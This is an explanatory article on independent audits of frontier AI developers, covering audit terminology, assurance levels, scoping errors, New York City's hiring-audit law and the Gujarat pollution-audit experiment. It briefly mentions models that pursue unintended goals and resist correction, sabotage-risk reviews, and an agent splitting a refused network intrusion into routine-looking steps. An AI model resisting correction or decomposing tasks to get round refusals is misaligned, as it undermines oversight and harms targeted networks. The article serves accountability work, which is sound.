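# Independent audits of AI developers: safety, and the proposals to cover environmental claims

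## What an independent audit is

An independent audit of an AI developer is an examination by an outside body of the developer's practices and its claims about itself. The auditor reviews evidence, much of it not public, and states a conclusion about whether the claims are accurate or the practices meet some standard. Accountants have long audited company finances, and food, electrical goods and aircraft also undergo outside checks, but audits of AI developers are only a few years old. Most of the writing about them concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them). Most of it also concerns safety and security, such as whether a model could be stolen or could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A smaller body of work proposes outside checks on energy, water and carbon figures.

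### Who counts as an outsider

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), two international standards bodies' vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies reviews by who performs them. A first-party review comes from the organization that provides the thing under review, as when OpenAI's staff test an OpenAI model. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a bank testing a model before buying access. A third-party review comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing under review.

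Under these definitions, a consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. So if a developer hires an outside testing firm, picks the tests and decides what the firm may publish, the review is arguably first-party, even if it carries the firm's name.

Sources differ on whether government bodies count as third parties. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers among its second parties, because they represent users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of AI developers, treats pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as third-party work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third party" even more broadly, for any outside party that assesses, evaluates, audits or verifies an AI system.

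### Audit, evaluation, verification, certification

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing.

An *evaluation* is any measurement of what an AI model, system or organization can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model fifty hacking tasks and count how many it completes. That count alone is not enough to determine whether the developer kept a promise.

*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. For example, an outsider might compare the amount of computing power a developer says it used to train a model with the logs. ISO/IEC uses the word only for claims about things that have already happened, and uses *validation* for checking whether a claim about the future is plausible. The difference matters for AI because many safety commitments concern what a company will do if a later model turns out to be dangerous, and nobody can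 verify those yet.

An *audit* is broader than an evaluation or a verification, and can use both as evidence. The auditor gathers information about an organization, process or product and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set in advance. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a review by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest level of rigor they propose.

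*Certification* is a formal third-party statement that something meets specified requirements. It often follows an audit, but many audits don't lead to a certificate. For example, a certifier might attest that a developer's internal procedures conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organization. That certificate would cover the procedures without establishing whether any particular model is dangerous. When a company makes the same kind of statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration.

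### The parts of an audit

A developer might publish this statement: "Before release we ran every cyberattack test that our safety policy requires, and the model stayed below our danger threshold." This is a *claim* that an auditor could check.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, separates the thing being audited (here the model and the testing) from the information somebody has produced about it (the published sentence) (IAASB, 2021). Often the developer measures and the auditor checks the measurement. In a "direct engagement", the auditor also does the measuring, which for AI would mean running the cyberattack tests from scratch.

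The *criteria* are the law, standard or published commitment against which the auditor judges the developer, which in the example is the developer's own safety policy. IAASB wants criteria that are relevant, complete, neutral and understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach similar results. It rules out vague expectations, so an auditor can't use "our model is acceptably safe" until someone says what acceptable means. A developer's own policy is most likely to fall short on completeness. If the policy omits a type of attack, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer ran every required test, even if it never tested for that attack. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that checking a very thin claim, such as a company's assurance that it "thought about safety", achieves little. They want auditors to judge developers against laws and industry practice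 as well as the developers' own claims.

The auditor then needs enough *evidence* of good enough quality. IAASB's rules of thumb, which it says have important exceptions, rank outside sources above the company's own, direct observation above inquiry, and documents above recollection. In the example, a manager's word that the tests took place is weak evidence, dated logs are better, and rerunning a sample of the tests is better still. A great deal of weak evidence may not make up for a lack of strong evidence. The auditor also has to decide which errors are material, meaning that they could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decisions. A missing category of tests is probably material, but a handful of crashed test runs among thousands probably isn't.

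In the *conclusion*, auditors can accept the claim, accept it with an exception for some part, reject it, or decline to conclude. IAASB does not allow them to accept the claim without exception if the developer withholds evidence they need to reduce the risk of error enough.

Last, an audit needs a *reader who relies on it*, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or the public. The people responsible for the matter under audit can be among the readers, but the IAASB says they can't be the only ones. The reader may be in the same company, as when a supervisory board wants a check on its executives. A report that goes only to the team whose work it covers is closer to advice than to an audit.

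### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an audit's conclusion gives its readers. The IAASB recognizes two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with the law in question. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion in negative form: "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach of that law.

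A negative conclusion, in which the auditor reports having noticed nothing wrong, deserves suspicion because an auditor who hardly looked could report the same. As a safeguard, the IAASB requires limited assurance work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. Limited assurance can still fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with identical wording can rest on very different amounts of work. The threshold for a material error is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. An auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance but couldn't get the evidence is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

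The risk of a wrong conclusion has three sources. The developer's claim may be wrong, since cyberattack tests are easy to misconfigure. The developer's internal checks may then fail to catch the mistake, and the auditor's procedures may miss it too. The auditor controls only its own procedures, so it should do more work when the developer's internal checks are poor. IAASB treats assessing this risk as a matter of professional judgment, not precise calculation.

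Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues adapt these grades of assurance to AI in a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels, on which reasonable assurance corresponds to the second level.

### The expectation gap

The public tends to expect more from an audit than auditors have agreed to provide, typically a guarantee that there is no fraud. This difference is called the *expectation gap*. Brundage and colleagues report that financial auditing still struggles with it, even after decades of practice and the reforms that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron.

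Part of the gap comes from ordinary auditing rules. Under the IAASB framework, an auditor may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise, or unless the job is specifically to authenticate them. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers a fixed period and is no guarantee that the process will keep working afterwards. Few people who see the word "audited" would guess that these rules apply, though neither is unreasonable.

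Readers could easily misunderstand the conclusion of an AI audit. In the cyberattack example, a clean conclusion means that the developer ran the tests in its own policy and that one model stayed below one threshold on those tests. A newspaper reader may take it to mean that the model is safe. The conclusion doesn't cover biological weapons, whether someone could steal the model, or the version the company releases next month. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

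The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) tells accountants not to use the words "audit" and "assurance" in reports where they might confuse readers about what kind of work was done. AI has no settled equivalent. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

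### From verifiable claims to AVERI

The idea of auditing AI developers grew partly out of dissatisfaction with ethics principles. By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published such principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, which are statements that could turn out false and whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and argument. The paper drew a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft mainly because of the laws, technologies and institutions around it rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

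"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations, the first of which was a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. There were no established techniques for auditing AI systems at the time. The paper said the auditor could be a public body with the power to impose penalties or a private group of experts. It expressed doubt that licensing auditors would work across so varied a field, and it left open who would pay.

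Miles Brundage, one of the lead authors, was then at OpenAI. He left in October 2024 and the next year cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly on January 15, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI promotes audits and works on standards for them. It does not plan to become an audit firm, though Brundage mentions plans for a few pilots in *The Launch of AVERI*. He also describes the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped found, as an early "bronze standard" that needs a more demanding successor.

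*Frontier AI Auditing* came out with the launch. The 2020 report had covered self-driving cars, medical systems and search engines. The new paper covers only companies whose systems are no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and it asks auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. Its definition of an audit now includes deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper concedes that frontier AI auditing, defined this way, did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators could only query a model as a customer would, and they usually worked under confidential contracts whose terms varied.

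Many of the people making this case have a stake in it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which do outside testing, co-wrote the 2026 paper, as did staff of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that also helps fund AVERI. They may still be right, but their stake is a reason to check their evidence. Their main example from AI itself is that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testing helps, but weaker evidence for audits in the full sense, because hardly anyone has carried one out.

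The idea has still spread quickly. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Three US states have begun to create a legal basis for audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Why an outsider, and why one with inside access

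Developers judge their own work under commercial pressure, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release loses money and market position if it decides against release. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, which an outsider may not do.

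The other reason is that much of the evidence is legitimately confidential. A full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would be useful to that person. Details of a company's defenses help thieves, and training methods are trade secrets. Some models never leave the company, so outsiders have nothing to test.

Audits would be unnecessary if developers could publish all their evidence for anyone to check, or if they had no conflict of interest and the public could take their word for it. Because the evidence is secret and developers do have a conflict of interest, someone who doesn't answer to the developer has to see the private material and report on it in public. The public then has to trust the auditor, and so far developers have had a large say in who that is. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)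 criticizes the fact that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies chose.

The same reasoning now extends to energy, water and carbon. A developer compiles its own figures and benefits if they are low, while records that would help to check them, such as logs of the computing behind each training run, are usually private. The 2020 report had already included the resources used by AI systems among the things an auditor could examine. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) argues that current checks concentrate on harms from the use of AI, so a system can be labelled "ethical" even if nobody has examined the energy used to train it. Auditors could build on existing standards for this work. IAASB uses a greenhouse gas statement as a standard example of auditable information, and its *ISSA 5000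 Extracts for Limited Assurance and Reasonable Assurance Engagements* (2026) keep the same two grades of assurance for sustainability reporting.

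## Deciding what to audit and against which standard

Whoever commissions an audit has to decide what the auditor will examine, which risks matter and which rules to judge the developer by. A bad choice is hard to correct later, because an auditor can work carefully and still examine the wrong things.

### A model, a system or the whole company

A *model* is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. A *system*, which is what people use, consists of the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, filters that block some requests and answers, and any tools the model can operate, such as a web browser. The company has many models and systems, the staff who make decisions about them, and the computers that run them.

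The right unit to audit depends on who will rely on the audit. A hospital choosing an AI assistant mostly cares about the system it will buy. A government worried about spies stealing a model needs to know about the company's security, which testing the chatbot won't reveal. Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company the most important unit. They accept that a single audit may cover less, but want its conclusions related to the company as a whole.

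Their reason is that auditors can be right about what they examined and still give readers the wrong idea of how risky the company is. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen. Suppose again that a developer claims its model stayed below a danger threshold on cyberattack tests, and that an auditor has confirmed this.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved product and treating it as typical. Frontier developers have many versions of their models at once, including unfinished ones, previews for business partners, versions adapted for one customer and internal research models. An auditor might test the public chatbot while the developer's own engineers use a version with fewer safeguards and permission to run code on company servers. The finding about the chatbot would be true, but readers would learn little from it about the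 riskier version.

*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same and the system around it changes. Suppose an auditor tested a chatbot in March, when it could only write text. In April the developer lets it run code and loosens a filter. Nobody has retrained the model, but the March result no longer describes the system people are using. A developer can cause the same error from the start by giving the auditor a test setup that doesn't match the public one.

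Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model may refuse a request in a chat window to break into a company's network. Someone could then put it inside an agent, which is software that lets a model work through a long task by itself, and split the job into steps: list the machines on the network, find out what software they run, and write a script that tries a set of passwords. The model may do every step because each looks like routine IT work. An auditor who tests only the bare model can miss this risk. The auditor may also overstate the danger of a model with alarming abilities if the system around it has strong controls.

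The last error is a *mismatch of security boundaries*. The developer may protect its public service well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but protect the servers that store the weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and think there are probably more cases that aren't public.

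They present these errors as predictions and don't document any AI audits that failed in these ways, which would be difficult when so few audits exist. The predictions are still plausible because they depend only on the ordinary facts that developers run many versions, change them often and keep their most valuable files out of public view.

Auditing a whole company is much more expensive, though, and Brundage and colleagues admit it is hard to do in practice. They want the lead auditor to look at models and systems, governance (who decides on a release, and what pressures they face) and computing hardware. Hardware matters because records of how a company used its chips can reveal a large training run, or an internal model, that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

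A cheaper option is to audit one system and list the assumptions under which the result applies to the whole company, such as "no other version in use has weaker filters". Readers can then see what the auditor did not check.

Brundage and colleagues add that if a company only builds products on another company's model, an audit of its product is fully credible only when someone has also audited the underlying model. Their proposal focuses on developers that keep their weights private. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, so an audit of those filters is much less useful.

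### Which risks to cover

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover at least four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, where people use AI for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, disinformation or sexual images of children.
- Unintended system behavior, which ranges from an agent permanently deleting important files to a model that pursues goals its developer never intended and resists correction.
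- Information security, meaning theft of weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the models themselves.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that a chatbot brings on or feeds, and help with self-harm.

They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. The categories covered everything except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers decided which harms were significant enough to count, and a database of past incidents can't include kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet.

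The list deliberately covers only harms directly linked to something the company did or failed to do. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing analytical skills because they leave thinking to AI. Energy, water and carbon are not on it either.

A single audit doesn't have to cover all four categories, but its report should name the ones it skipped.

### Choosing the criteria

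An auditor could judge a frontier developer against the developer's own safety policy, a statute, or the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues rated how fully each of these standards covers the four categories. For company policies, they looked at documents from developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

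| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behavior | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The ratings show which topics the rules include, not how strict the rules are, so a policy could cover information security "fully" and still require too little security.

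A developer's *own safety policy* typically sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Passing an audit against this policy shows that the company kept its promises, which is useful to know when competitors are pushing it to release quickly, but doesn't show that those promises were adequate. Suppose company A promises a hundred tests and runs ninety-five, while company B promises ten and runs all ten. B gets the cleaner report, though A did far more testing. If such audits became common, they would reward companies for promising less. A company can also rewrite its policy shortly before a release that would have broken it, so the auditor should at least report which version applied and what had changed.

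Company policies are still worth using as a standard because they exist now, they are specific to the company's models, and a company can't easily complain that its own rules are unreasonable. The best fix is probably for the auditor to report separately on whether the company followed its policy and whether the policy is good enough. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measurements and criteria where the company's are poor.

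A company can't edit a *statute*, and breaking it has legal consequences. A pass means that the company met its legal duties, which may be modest. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), points out that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California responded by letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. An auditor applying this type of law may therefore end up checking a company against its own policy again.

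The *EU Code* covers more than the other two, so readers would learn about a wider range of risks from a pass against it. It also leaves much to the developer, which writes its own safety framework and proposes how much risk is acceptable. It covers social harms only in part. Because the Code is voluntary, an auditor should find out what the company signed before auditing against it.

*ISO/IEC 42001*, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, and applies to any organization that develops, provides or uses AI. To conform, an organization needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a process for assessing risks and effects on others, internal audits, regular management reviews and a way to correct failures. A certificate covers only this management system, since the standard sets no threshold for how dangerous a model may be. An organization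 could therefore follow its documented procedures, be certified and still release a dangerous model.

The organization also chooses the boundaries of the management system. A developer could include its customer-facing products and exclude its research models, so the certificate would cover only part of its portfolio. Anyone relying on the certificate should read its scope statement first.

None of these four is good enough alone for a frontier developer. An audit against several of them is more useful if the auditor gives a separate conclusion for each, because a single overall "pass" could hide a weak safety policy behind a sound management process.

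### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried mandatory AI audits in hiring, and much of what went wrong came from the law's scope. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023 after delays. It allows employers to use certain software to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

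The auditor's main job is to calculate *impact ratios*. For software that selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each group went forward, then divides that share by the share for the most successful group. In the city's illustration, 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%) went forward, which gives Black men a ratio of 0.806. For software that scores candidates, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scored above the median.

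American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software had a ratio of 0.5 would comply by publishing the number, although it might violate other laws. So "audited under Local Law 144" means only that someone has done the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that news outlets nevertheless described the law as making companies prove their software free of bias, another example of the expectation gap.

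The larger problem was deciding which software the law covered. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. An employer that gives a résumé-scoring tool 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample therefore needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same tool but weights all three equally doesn't need one, unless it lets the score overrule the rest. A candidate couldn't tell which employer needed the audit, and a regulator would have to look inside the company to find out. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and they don't have to report that decision to anyone.

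For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

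Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer in that group might use no such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that it didn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, might have put the audit somewhere hard to find, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders can count only the employers that comply, a problem the paper calls *null compliance*. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them. The replies came from a small, self-selected group, but they fit the view that many employers decided for themselves that they were exempt. The study's sample also leaned toward employers of Cornell University graduates, and the students checking the websites couldn't see notices that employers sent only after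 someone applied.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine fell below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad ratios, because anyone suing for discrimination could use them as evidence, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues also found that employers had left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules permit for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

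The situation had changed little by early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Gerchick and colleagues also showed that many of the tools with acceptable ratios might fail the four-fifths rule if the calculation included applicants whose race or sex was unknown.

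Even a complete set of audits would have had gaps. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability. Several employers can rely on one audit that pools their data, so the published ratio may not describe any one of them. Hiring usually involves several tools and people, so a test of one tool can miss discrimination that arises from the combination, much as a test of one model can miss what an agent built on it will do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

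The law's enforcement failed as well as its scope. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, where the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems.

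The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research division. Better enforcement should catch employers who post defective audits or misapply the test for which tools count, but it can't affect employers who apply the test correctly and whose tools fall just outside it.

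Wright and colleagues propose changing the definition so that the law covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Some employers would then have to audit software that barely affects their decisions. They would also lose a reason to rely on it less. The current law does seem to have had some effect of this kind, since one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The proposal still looks right, because an outsider can check what software produces but not how much weight a manager gave it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also cites the law as an example of scope too narrow to change what employers do. A frontier AI law would repeat the mistake if it required audits only of models that the developer considered dangerous.

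### Questions for a proposed scope

These questions can expose a weak scope before anyone signs a contract or passes a law:

- What decision will the reader make with the audit, and does that decision depend on a model, a system or the company?
- Which versions of the model exist, including internal ones, and which of them will nobody examine?
- Does the setup under audit match the one people use, and what changes would cancel the conclusion?
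- Could a thief or an insider bypass everything the auditor looked at?
- Which of the four risk categories does the audit leave out, and will a hurried reader notice?
- Who wrote the criteria, when did they last change, and could a company pass more easily by promising less?
- What result would count as a failure? If there isn't one, the exercise is disclosure and shouldn't carry the name of a safety audit.
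- Who decides whether the duty to have an audit applies, and can an outsider check that decision?
- If no audit appears, can the public tell an exempt company from one that is hiding a bad result? A duty to publish a reasoned claim of exemption would help here.

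## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently. Carbon credit verifiers are hired this way, and so would be the licensed auditors in the leading American proposals for AI, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

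### How the conflict of interest works

This arrangement can distort an auditor's work even without a bribe. Suppose an audit firm earns $500,000 a year from a developer and discovers a serious gap in the developer's cyberattack testing. The firm might lose next year's contract if it reports the gap bluntly, but it would probably face no penalty for a vague report, because few outsiders could tell the difference. Fixing the fee in advance only partly helps because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favorable finding.

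AI evaluators who charge no fee face the same pressure, because their research depends on early access to new models and developers decide who gets it. A developer can also withdraw free computing credits, such as those METR has received from OpenAI.

Developers can also shop around for a lenient auditor. If clients prefer lenient firms, those firms will take business from stricter ones, even if no firm lowers its standards. The pressure to be lenient is greatest for a firm that gets most of its income from one client, because losing that client could put it out of business. This is a realistic danger in AI, where audit firms are small and have few developers to work for.

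Credit ratings provide some evidence that payment affects judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by the economists Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The best-known case from financial auditing is Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

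Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had audited it for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, for several years EY did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Better rules on how auditors are paid might not have prevented this, so somebody also has to check whether auditors are doing the work.

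### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants still reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

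Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). This covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
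- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000 and the rest got 40,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants as well, without warning the auditors.

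Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that only 56% were, so auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Their reports on soot and dust were especially suspicious. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the re-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

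The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. Auditors still reported that 39% of plants were just under the soot and dust limit, while the re-checks found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). That is a substantial reduction because the dirtiest plants were far over the limits. For organic pollution in wastewater, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30.

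This result is less solid than the one on false reports. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and most of them stayed over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or had utilities cut off in over 70% of the cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where it found 1 to 1.5 times the limit.

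The experiment tested all the changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the rules, for example by colluding with the people who do the re-checks. The researchers tentatively estimated that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits.

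Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. Software assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Plants now pay a fixed price for the audit. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

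### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives from Gujarat should carry over to audits of AI developers. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more pollution at plants that couldn't choose their auditor. So honest reporting depended on who could fire the auditors and whether anyone checked their work, rather than on finding more honest auditors.

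The re-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney about ten days later, use the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a safety policy is adequate, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree. The model may also have changed by the time the second team arrives.

A second team could still check parts of an AI audit by repeating them. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model and its settings, the team can rerun a random sample of the automated tests fairly cheaply. To repeat interviews and security reviews, it would need the same access to the company as the first team. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat some audits in full, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They loosely estimate that even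 the least demanding audit in their scheme would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A frontier developer could easily afford to have one in five audits repeated, but finding a second team might be difficult.

Gujarat also had a regulator that plants took seriously. About one in ten of the study's plants that filed audits had its utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. If no authority can act on an unfavorable AI audit, a more honest auditor may do little to change the developer's behavior.

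### Changing who selects and pays

*Assignment by a regulator* removes the auditor's fear of losing a client and the developer's chance to shop for a lenient firm. It requires a public body to keep a list of qualified auditors and match them to developers. An auditor may also spend months learning how a company works and then be sent elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning is expensive, as it is in financial auditing. The same surely applies to frontier AI.

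The main objection to choosing auditors at random is that AI has too few of them. A random draw could assign specialists in deceptive models to review defenses against biological weapons. Developers will also object to showing their secrets to a firm they haven't vetted. A regulator could address both concerns by drawing only from firms with the right skills and security clearance, although that might leave only one or two firms.

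In a *levy-funded pool*, all developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would pay for several audits a year, since Brundage and colleagues guess that a multi-month audit would cost $1 million or more.

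This plan relies on developers' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, and companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results. Legislators could fix this by making the levy compulsory, though companies would then argue about which spending counts. At least one developer that would have to pay supports some form of pooling. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, quotes Anthropic's proposal for government or pooled funding that would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

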